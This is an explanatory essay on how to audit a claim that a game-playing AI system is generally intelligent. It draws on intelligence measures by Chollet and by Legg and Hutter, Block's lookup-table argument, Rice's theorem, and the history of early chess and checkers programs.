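# Is a Game-Playing System Generally Intelligent? How to Audit the Claim

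## What the claim says and what an audit has to decide

Since the 1950s, researchers have written programs that play games such as chess, Go and checkers, and they have often described the techniques inside them as general intelligence, or at least as a step towards it. Such claims date back to the early chess programs and continued in 2026 with the dispute over whether OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, usually judged against people, though theorists have also tried to define it formally. A narrow system is competent only at the tasks its makers built or trained it for. Auditing a claim of general intelligence means having someone other than the maker check it against evidence.

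An invented case helps separate the questions. A company builds E, a program that chooses moves in one strategy game. E beats the best human players in a public match. The company then announces that E won because of its "reasoning core", and that this core is general intelligence.

### Three claims in one announcement

The announcement contains at least three claims, and a reader could accept one of them and reject the rest:

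- The skill claim: E plays this game very well.
- The technique claim: the method inside E would work on other problems after people had adapted it.
- The generality claim: E itself could master other tasks without its makers' help.

Matches can settle the skill claim without a theory of intelligence, so long as the company states the conditions. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested DeepMind's program AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs, at one minute per move on stated hardware. AlphaZero lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to Elmo, a program for shogi (Japanese chess).

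The technique claim depends on how much work people have to do to move the technique from one game to another. Silver and colleagues say the older champion chess programs do not carry over to other problems "without significant human effort". Their own algorithm began as a Go player, and they moved it to chess and shogi with the same network design and almost the same settings. That is good evidence for a technique claim, at least among board games whose rules the program is given from the start. It is not evidence for the generality claim, because the team trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, and no instance had to learn a second game.

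Whether a new task supports the generality claim depends on who had seen it beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system has not met. Developer-aware generalization also requires that the situations be new to the system's developers. Suppose E's engineers expect a test on a larger board and write a routine for larger boards. E may then cope with a board it has never played on, but the engineers, not E, will have anticipated the change. To support its announcement, the company needs to show developer-aware generalization.

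People readily infer general ability from skill because the inference mostly works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things too. A program's skill may have come straight from its engineers. The company could reply that critics always change the standard, so that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence. Chollet, who quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck on this "AI effect", answers that the complaint confuses the intelligence of the people who wrote the program with the program itself. That seems right for a hand-written chess program and less obviously right for a system that learns. Chollet grants that a learning machine may be intelligent and denies only that high skill after training proves it.

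### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The company might also call E "strong AI", and an auditor should then ask what the company means by it. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, with understanding and other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. In common use, "strong AI" has come to mean AGI. *Stronger* (Craft, 2016), a thesis on the researchers pursuing it, contrasts "narrow" systems, which are good at one task, with a "strong" AI as flexible and adaptable as a human being.

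Searle's argument against the thesis about minds is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, based only on their shapes. He becomes so good at this that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program, whatever the program is, is not enough for understanding. He first considers the reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors, and he would still understand no Chinese.

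Both sides of that exchange agree about the inputs, the outputs and the rule book. Those are the kind of facts an auditor of E can collect, so even a complete copy of E's code would not settle the dispute. An audit can examine E's capability, meaning what it does and what it can learn to do. If the company means Searle's sense, the auditor has to decline that part of the claim, because if Searle is right, E might have every ability the announcement promises and still have no mind.

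### How an engine chooses a move

Since the earliest days of computer chess, engines have mostly combined search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, with an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. Plaat (2020) calls this the search-eval architecture in *Learning to Play*.

Suppose E has three legal moves and the opponent has three replies to each. E scores the nine resulting positions from its own point of view, so higher scores are better for E. The numbers come from a small example by Plaat.

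| E's move | Scores after each of the opponent's replies | Score E can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Moves A and C can both lead to a 6, but only if the opponent blunders. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for E, so each move is worth its lowest number, and E plays B, which guarantees 2. This rule is called minimax. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets E skip some positions. Once E knows that B guarantees 2, it looks at the first reply to C, finds a 1, and can drop C without examining the other two positions. At best, pruning cuts a search of a million final positions to on the order of a thousand.

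Nothing in that procedure mentions a particular game, and a company could truthfully call it general. The knowledge of the game sits in the scores. In tic-tac-toe a program can search to the end and score wins, losses and draws, since there are only 5,478 legal positions. Chess has roughly 10^47, and Plaat works out that a visit to each, at a billionth of a second apiece, would take about 3 × 10^30 years. So the engine stops after some number of moves and calls its evaluation function. In the traditional design this is a weighted sum,

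$$h(s) = c_1 f_1(s) + c_2 f_2(s) + \ldots + c_n f_n(s),$$

where *s* is the position, each *f* measures a feature such as the balance of pieces or the safety of the king, and each *c* is the weight of that feature. Experts choose the features, and the team often spends years on tuning. Plaat points out that chess code which gives a queen 900 points is of no use in checkers, which has no queens. An engine of this type can have a perfectly general search and no ability whatever outside its game.

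Self-play is a way of getting the evaluation without the experts: the system learns from games against itself. In AlphaZero a neural network takes in the position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move (*p*) and an estimate of the final result (*v*). The search uses both. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and has not yet tried often, and it returns its own, better-informed preferences among the moves (*π*). The program plays the game out on that basis, and the rules supply the actual result (*z*): −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to make this quantity smaller:

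$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result. The second pulls the moves the network suggests without search towards those the search found, and the last keeps the parameters from growing too large. Training starts from random play, and each improved network plays the next round of games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It searched about 80 thousand positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million.

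E might instead be a language model, a network trained on text that produces text. To move a piece, such a model needs a harness, the software that handles its tools, memory and inputs. At each turn the harness describes the position to the model in words or symbols, reads a move from the reply, checks that the move is legal, and perhaps stores notes for later turns. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes a similar product, *AI People*, a game from the Prague company GoodAI. OpenAI's GPT supplies the characters' dialogue and behaviour, and the developers added other modules, including a short-term memory. If E's harness lets the model call an ordinary search program, that program, rather than the "reasoning core", may be responsible for most of the good moves.

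### What went in before the test

A system's priors and experience therefore matter as much as its score. Priors are what the system had before it encountered a task, and experience is the practice or data it then received. AlphaZero had modest priors: the rules of each game, a way of encoding the board and the moves, the tree search, and the typical number of legal moves, which the team used to set how much the program explored. Its experience was enormous. According to Plaat, AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which the team derived AlphaZero, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A language model's priors include the text it trained on beforehand, which may include many books about the game.

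Chollet worries that with unlimited priors or unlimited experience, a developer can "buy" any level of skill. His deliberately crude example is a lookup table that stores situations with a good action for each and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, the table could master any video game without getting better at anything else. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that data and prior knowledge can inflate a score at chess or Go, but disputes his view that intelligence as a whole reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. An auditor of E doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because both sides accept that scores can be inflated.

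Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data. If E's training text included forum discussions of the "new" games in the test, a good score would partly reflect answers E had already seen. The risk grows with each use of a test, because the company sees the questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data in the tests, so that an auditor can later detect whether a model has trained on them.

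### What the auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a choice. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights (the network's learned parameters) and the internal activity, and retrain the system. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, source code and the company's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code as part of white-box access. That wider definition is more convenient for game engines, where code and weights work together.

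That discussion treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Such access gives evidence about the actual system being audited, lets the auditor try inputs nobody has tried, and works the same way whatever is inside the system. It is nearly enough for auditing E's skill claim. It can also count heavily against the generality claim. If E is properly set up and still cannot learn ten simple new games, that is strong evidence against the claim, and the auditor can get it without reading any code.

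Success is harder to interpret. The company's claim is about one component, the reasoning core, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box testing does not let an auditor study components separately. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaws. If E does learn the ten games, the auditor still has to determine whether the credit belongs to the core, the harness, or an engineer who guessed which games were coming. Answering that requires the code, the logs and the training data.

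### What the auditor needs

Brundage and colleagues wrote their rules for claims about safety and security at the leading AI companies, but most of the rules also apply to claims about intelligence. The auditor first needs a specific claim, since "our reasoning core is general intelligence" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, given the rules of ten games that neither E nor its makers have seen, and no more practice than a human beginner gets, E will beat the typical beginner in at least seven. The numbers are arbitrary, and the company can dispute them as long as it does so before the test.

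The claim then needs a test that could refute it. Six wins would refute the version above. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before results are known, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. This also protects the company, because critics cannot make the criteria stricter after E has met them. The test must also measure what it is meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Ten variants of E's home game would test adaptation only within one family of games. Ten games of quick reflexes would favour machines over people for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

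The auditor's access has to match the claim, and the auditor should report what the company refused to show. The auditor also has to be independent of the company, and must be the one who picks the games and decides what counts as success. Payment must not depend on the verdict, and the lead auditor must not hold shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the payment rule is enough, since an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client still has a reason to be lenient. They would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections on the record.

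A verdict also covers only one version of E, with one harness and one set of settings. If the company changes any of these in a way that matters, the auditor has to review the verdict.

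## What theory says a test or an inspection can prove

Philosophers disagree about whether an auditor could determine if E is intelligent by trying every input it could ever receive. Much of the disagreement goes back to an argument about a machine that nobody could build.

### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one is told. That view is a tidied-up version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's argument has five steps:

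1. On the view he attacks, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever an examiner types is intelligent.
2. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, and so is the number in which one party's replies all make sense.
3. A very large team could in principle write out all the sensible conversations and store them in a machine.
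4. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence it looks for conversations that match everything so far. It can therefore respond sensibly for an hour, whatever the examiner types.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever line it prints.

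If steps 2 to 5 hold, the view in step 1 is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

The obvious objection is to step 5, since people design every machine and one could always give them the credit. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as parents don't deserve the credit for their children's every thought. He objects to the table specifically because a programmer wrote each of its replies. In his chess example, Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two. Anyone who learns his method will stop treating that score as evidence of Jones's skill.

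A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If that is right, Block has not shown that an auditor must inspect a system's internals.

The more common reply is that the table could not exist. Block himself starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumes that an hour-long conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is refuting a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable. An opponent could amend the definition to require that the system produce sensible responses while avoiding this explosion of possibilities. But that amendment puts a condition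 on what happens inside the machine, which is what Block had argued for.

His answer works against the philosophical view, but an auditor needs evidence about a machine that exists, so physical limits matter a great deal. For tic-tac-toe, a table of every position fits easily on any computer, so perfect play shows nothing about how a program works. Chess has far too many legal positions for a full table, and a program that plays well in positions nobody has prepared must be doing something other than retrieval. To draw that conclusion, the auditor needs one fact from inside the machine, its size.

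It also needs positions that E's makers couldn't prepare for. To fool an auditor, a table of stored replies has to cover only the conversations or games in the test, not every possible one. If the makers know which ten games are coming, ten well-chosen sets of replies might be enough, and those would fit on a laptop.

### Intelligence as a weighted total

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, accept the consequence that Block finds absurd. If a giant table really could succeed in a huge range of situations, they would call it highly intelligent, however clumsy its insides. Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turn it into a formula:

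$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in M} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent: any rule that takes the history of what has happened so far and chooses the next action, possibly with some randomness.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a prediction task. At each step it returns an observation and a reward, with probabilities that a computer program could calculate.
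- *M* is the set of all such environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
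- 2^(−*K*) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate environments with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess "one". If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

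Suppose only three environments exist: a coin game, a small maze and E's strategy game. Their complexities, invented for this example, are 2, 5 and 9 bits. The specialist below plays the strategy game perfectly and fails at the other two. The generalist is mediocre at all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
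| Maze | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strategy game | 9 bits | 0.002 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.002** | **0.14** |

The generalist scores about seventy times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, picks that action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

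However, simple environments dominate the total, so the formula does not strictly reward breadth. An agent that is perfect at the coin game and useless elsewhere scores 0.25, more than the generalist. A real strategy game takes far more than 9 bits to describe, so even perfect play there would add very little to the score.

Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better where simple patterns are common, and the weights make them common. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The argument does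 seem to have a gap. Even if it is wise to prefer simple explanations of the world one lives in, it doesn't follow that success in simple worlds should count for so much more than success in complicated ones.

Nobody can compute *Υ* exactly. It depends on *K*, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment, and finding that program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them run forever, and no general method identifies which, so a researcher who finds a short description cannot be sure that it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter therefore call the formula a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating it with a sample of randomly generated environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. One proposal scores environments in order from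 the simplest up, but the agent must be reset between trials, or it could learn the order of the test.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes *K* by no more than a constant, since one machine can simulate another with a fixed amount of extra code. Measurements of complexity are therefore fairly robust to the choice of machine, but rankings of agents are much less so.

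The toy case shows why. We can build a new reference machine on which the one-bit program "0" means E's strategy game, and any program that starts with "1" runs the rest on the old machine. The shortest program for the strategy game drops from 9 bits to 1, while the coin game's rises from 2 to 3 and the maze's from 5 to 6. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.32, so their order has reversed although no agent has changed.

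Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choice of reference machine will bring any policy a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", arbitrarily close to the maximum score. They construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so an agent that departs from the policy loses nearly all further reward. The choice of machine can also make a high-scoring agent score badly. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has by definition the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but another machine can push its score almost to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

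The wrong reference machine does more harm to agents than to systems that only predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor with the wrong reference machine makes only a limited number of extra errors, however long the sequence. An agent that expects disaster if it departs from its usual behavior may never do so, and so never find out that it was wrong.

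Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Both could be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to simulate the other, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. An auditor who uses this kind of score in effect chooses a machine by choosing the language for describing the games and the weight each game carries, and ought to publish both before E plays.

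### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Legg and Hutter's formula is silent about how an agent came by its abilities. Chollet makes that the centre of his definition. A system is intelligent, on his account, to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. In his formal version, leaving out an average over possible training histories, each task contributes

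$$\text{weight} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in the range.

All three quantities in the fraction are measured by program length. The solution to a task is the shortest program that performs it at the required level of skill. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the share that its training data then adds, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the best solution to the training situations and the system's initial state. If training covers every case of a task, the generalisation difficulty is near zero, so mastering the task adds almost nothing to the score.

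Because that last quantity includes the initial system, it also accounts for the developers' work. If an engineer has given E a routine for larger boards, the initial code already contains the part of the solution that training left out, so success on those boards adds almost nothing to E's score. A measure that counted only what the system had seen would reward developers for doing the generalising themselves and credit the result to the program. Block's complaint about his table has the same form, because the programmers had already thought of the examiner's question even though the table had never received it.

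Game programs look weakest when judged on how much experience they need. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, which Chollet co-wrote, that superhuman programs for games like Go typically owe their success to optimisation over millions or billions of steps in a fixed environment. The ARC puzzle tests, which Chollet began in 2019, keep their official test tasks private and draw on basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and simple geometry. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games. Developers can still study the format. According to Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on the second version of the test. On Chollet's account, that practice counts against them.

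Whether this defines intelligence or only one important part of it is debatable, though even *On a measure of intelligence*, which disputes the wider claim, counts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence. Legg and Hutter would leave resource limits out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. That argument is about hardware. The two sides are closer on information, the subject of Chollet's fraction, because an agent that learns quickly from little data will also collect more reward on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's quantities, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depend on shortest programs, so nobody can compute either exactly, and both change with the choice of programming language.

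### One engine under both measures

E can serve as the example, with the three toy environments as the range of tasks. Suppose 70% of the solution to its home game is in the code at the start, practice supplies 20%, and E works out the last 10% itself. (Chollet's definitions don't require the parts to add up to the whole, but assuming they do keeps the arithmetic simple.) E plays the game perfectly, so with equal weights the game contributes 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. E scores nothing on the coin game or the maze, so its average over the three tasks is about 0.04. On Legg and Hutter's measure, E is the specialist and scores 0.002. Both figures are low, but they aren't comparable because the scales differ.

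Suppose the company answers its critics by releasing a new system, the bundle, which adds one hand-written program for the coin game and another for the maze. A third system, the learner, starts with 10% of each solution, gets 40% from practice, works out the remaining 50% itself, and reaches a skill of 0.5 on everything.

| System | Legg and Hutter's measure | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|
| E, home game only | 0.002 | 0.04 |
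| Bundle of three hand-written programs | 0.28 | 0 |
| Learner, mediocre at all three | 0.14 | 0.5 |

The bundle scores well above the learner on Legg and Hutter's measure. It gets no credit on Chollet's, because the developers had completed each solution before the system was given the task. That includes the strategy game if the new release contains a finished program for it.

The toy case is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, since their real set of environments is infinite and no company can write a program for each. But the simplest environments get most of the weight in their measure, so a large enough bundle of programs could still score very well. Leike and Hutter proved a strong version of this for a variant of the measure in which later rewards count for less. A lookup table can store the ideal agent's actions for the opening stretch of every possible interaction and do anything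 afterwards. If the opening stretch is long enough, the table's score comes as close to the ideal agent's as one likes. Such a table is a version of Block's machine, which therefore passes the most general behavioural test that anyone has written down.

A customer who wants good play in three known environments should buy the bundle. But the announced claim was that E could master other tasks without its makers' help, and Chollet's column is the relevant one for that claim. To fill it in, the auditor needs to know what the makers put into the system, and can't learn that from any number of matches.

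### What reading the program can settle

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits any tool an auditor might use to scan E's code for general intelligence. The theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide, correctly and in finite time, whether the program has it.

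"Can learn ten unfamiliar games" is a property of this kind, and no scanner can detect it in every case. Suppose a perfect scanner existed. Given a program G that has the ability, and any other program P and an input for it, we could write a new program that first runs P on that input, discards the result and then behaves exactly like G. If P eventually stops, the new program has G's ability. If P runs forever, the new program never makes a move, so it lacks the ability. Scanning the new program would therefore show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so a perfect scanner cannot exist.

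The theorem rules out a tool that works on every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. It doesn't apply if any one of these requirements is dropped. A scanner may return "don't know" in hard cases, a tester may accept a small risk of error, and an auditor examining only E doesn't need a method that works on every program.

Proofs about single programs are fairly common. For example, one can prove that a tic-tac-toe program never loses by checking it against all 5,478 positions. Chollet lists this kind of analysis among the established ways to evaluate AI and says it suits Connect Four, because the game's rules describe every possible situation. Legg and Hutter compare simple learning agents by reasoning from their designs alone. They argue that an agent basing its choices on the last two steps will generally outscore one that uses only the last step, because it can exploit every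 regularity the other can, plus some it can't, such as the pattern in a game that rewards alternating "up" and "down". They add that such comparisons become difficult once the agents are complex.

Negative results can be easier still to prove. If E's code can output only moves in its home game, an auditor can establish without a single match that the present version will never play another game. Rice's theorem, taken literally, also doesn't cover a program with a strict time limit on each move, because the program always stops and has only finitely many possible games in front of it. An auditor could in principle check them all, but as with Block's table, there are far too many to check in practice. Their number, more than Rice's theorem, prevents a complete check of a real engine.

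The theorem also has no bearing on questions about the text of the program. Whether E's source code contains a table of opening moves, or gives the queen 900 points, is something a person can look up. Much of an audit consists of questions like these, and the company's claim that a "reasoning core" chose the moves is partly one of them. (Some questions about the inner workings, such as whether a given instruction will ever run, are undecidable in general for related reasons.)

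Whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence depends on whether Block or Legg and Hutter are right. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence depends only on behaviour, so "has a universal intelligence above 0.1" is the kind of property the theorem covers, and no universal detector for it can exist. If Block is right, two programs with identical behaviour can differ in intelligence, and the theorem doesn't apply. The auditor would then need an account of which inner processes count. Block says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much more about what the richness is.

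### General over which tasks?

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems. It concerns methods that search a finite set of options for good ones without trying any option twice. All such methods perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning values to the options.

For example, a player might face three moves, left, middle and right, each of which either wins or loses. There are eight ways to assign wins and losses. A player who tries left first finds a win on that try in four of the eight cases, and so does a player who tries right first. If each tries two different moves, each finds a win in six of the eight. A player who uses the first result to choose the second move also finds a win in six, because when all eight cases are equally likely, the result of one move gives no information about the others.

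Suppose instead that every move to the right of a winning move also wins. Only four cases remain: no winning moves, right only, middle and right, or all three. A player who starts on the right now wins at once in three of the four cases, while a player who starts on the left does so in only one. Starting on the right is better only because the cases are restricted.

Some critics have taken theorems like this to show that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem assumes a uniform average over problems, which their formula does not use. Their measure gives simpler environments more weight, which is why one agent can be better than others "in general", but which environments are simple depends on the choice of reference machine. They acknowledge that people might not score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for information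 from the human senses, and they wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as high as people.

A claim that a system is general is incomplete until someone specifies the set of tasks or how to weight them. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes this set as its scope. Researchers in general game playing, whose programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it, consider only games that can be written in a common rule language. A company that calls E general without such a restriction is either claiming that E is superior across all possible tasks, which no system can be when all tasks are weighted equally, or has in mind a set of tasks that it hasn't disclosed.

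Naming the set also determines which games a test result applies to. Suppose the auditor draws ten games at random from a stated collection, and E reaches the agreed standard in seven. The usual 95% confidence interval for E's success rate over the whole collection is then about 35% to 93%. Seventy successes in a hundred games would narrow it to roughly 60% to 79%. The calculation gives no estimate for games outside the collection. To extend the result to them, the auditor needs a separate reason to think they resemble the games inside it.

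## Game and planning programs presented as steps to general AI, 1958–2021

For decades, researchers thought a machine that mastered chess ought to do well at other intellectual tasks, because people treat the game as a test of intellect. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

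They reasoned that nobody can play chess by calculating everything, so a good program would need heuristics, or rules of thumb about which moves deserve attention. They expected these to resemble the ones people use. Their own program worked from goals such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre, and it considered only moves that served one of them. They recognised that the argument would fail if somebody found a device that was to human thinking what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but quite unlike us. Such a machine would play excellent chess and teach us little about the mind, but they saw no sign of one.

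### The ten-year predictions

Simon had already gone further, in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the text, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
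- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

He added that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has.

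Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. One program had learned to tell an O from an A. Simon's group had a program that found proofs of theorems, and they were starting on another called the General Problem Solver. Elsewhere, a computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and Simon believed it used Palestrina's rules of counterpoint.

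Ten years later the best chess programs played like ordinary club amateurs. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The chess prediction was therefore wrong, but the larger claim had no deadline, so no failure in 1967 or any other year could refute it. If E's makers say that E will "soon" learn other tasks, an auditor should ask them for a date.

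In the speech, Simon and Newell also called a problem well-structured if people could state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with known, feasible techniques. A problem could fall short because its variables are words or symbols (as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy), because its goal is vague (as in judging a school system), or because nobody has a practical algorithm. They thought that most of the important decisions executives make lie towards the ill-structured end. Chess is ill-structured mainly because it lacks a practical algorithm, since a program can represent the position exactly and everyone agrees on what checkmate is. The same goes for checkers and theorem proving. Music does have a vague goal, though the rules of counterpoint presumably guided much of the composing. Simon and Newell therefore had some support for a technique claim about problems with a clear goal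 and no practical algorithm. But their prediction about the whole range of the human mind depended on problems with vague goals, for which they had almost no evidence.

According to Conversable Economist, overoptimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism wrong. Experts have also been too pessimistic. Plaat writes that specialists expected grandmaster-level play at Go to be at least ten years away when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

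### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM made a much more careful claim. His checkers program used search and a weighted sum of features, like the traditional engines described above, but it adjusted the weights itself. It compared its quick estimate of a position with the estimate it got by looking several moves ahead, then changed the weights to bring the two closer together. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of machine play the program could play better than the person who wrote it. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He wrote that the principles were "of course, applicable to many other situations".

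Exaggerated claims about Arthur Samuel's checkers program concerned its playing strength and came mostly from people other than Samuel. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's research newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, who built the later checkers program Chinook, checked this description in a book excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey won the state title only in 1966 and never played in the premier events. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

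Schaeffer also had Chinook analyse the moves. The game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program get a king for free. Nine moves later the program blundered by weakening its own back row, a move Samuel had annotated as a masterstroke. The blunder gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it, and afterwards he praised the machine for an ending "without one misstep".

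In a six-game rematch the following year, with Nealey posting his moves on cards, he won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. None of this did much to correct the story. Magazines and books of the 1970s called computers unbeatable at checkers, and in 1992 an official of Canada's research funding agency, explaining why it had rejected Schaeffer's proposal to study the game, asked him whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years before. (Schaeffer's team did solve checkers, in 2007. With perfect play it is a draw.)

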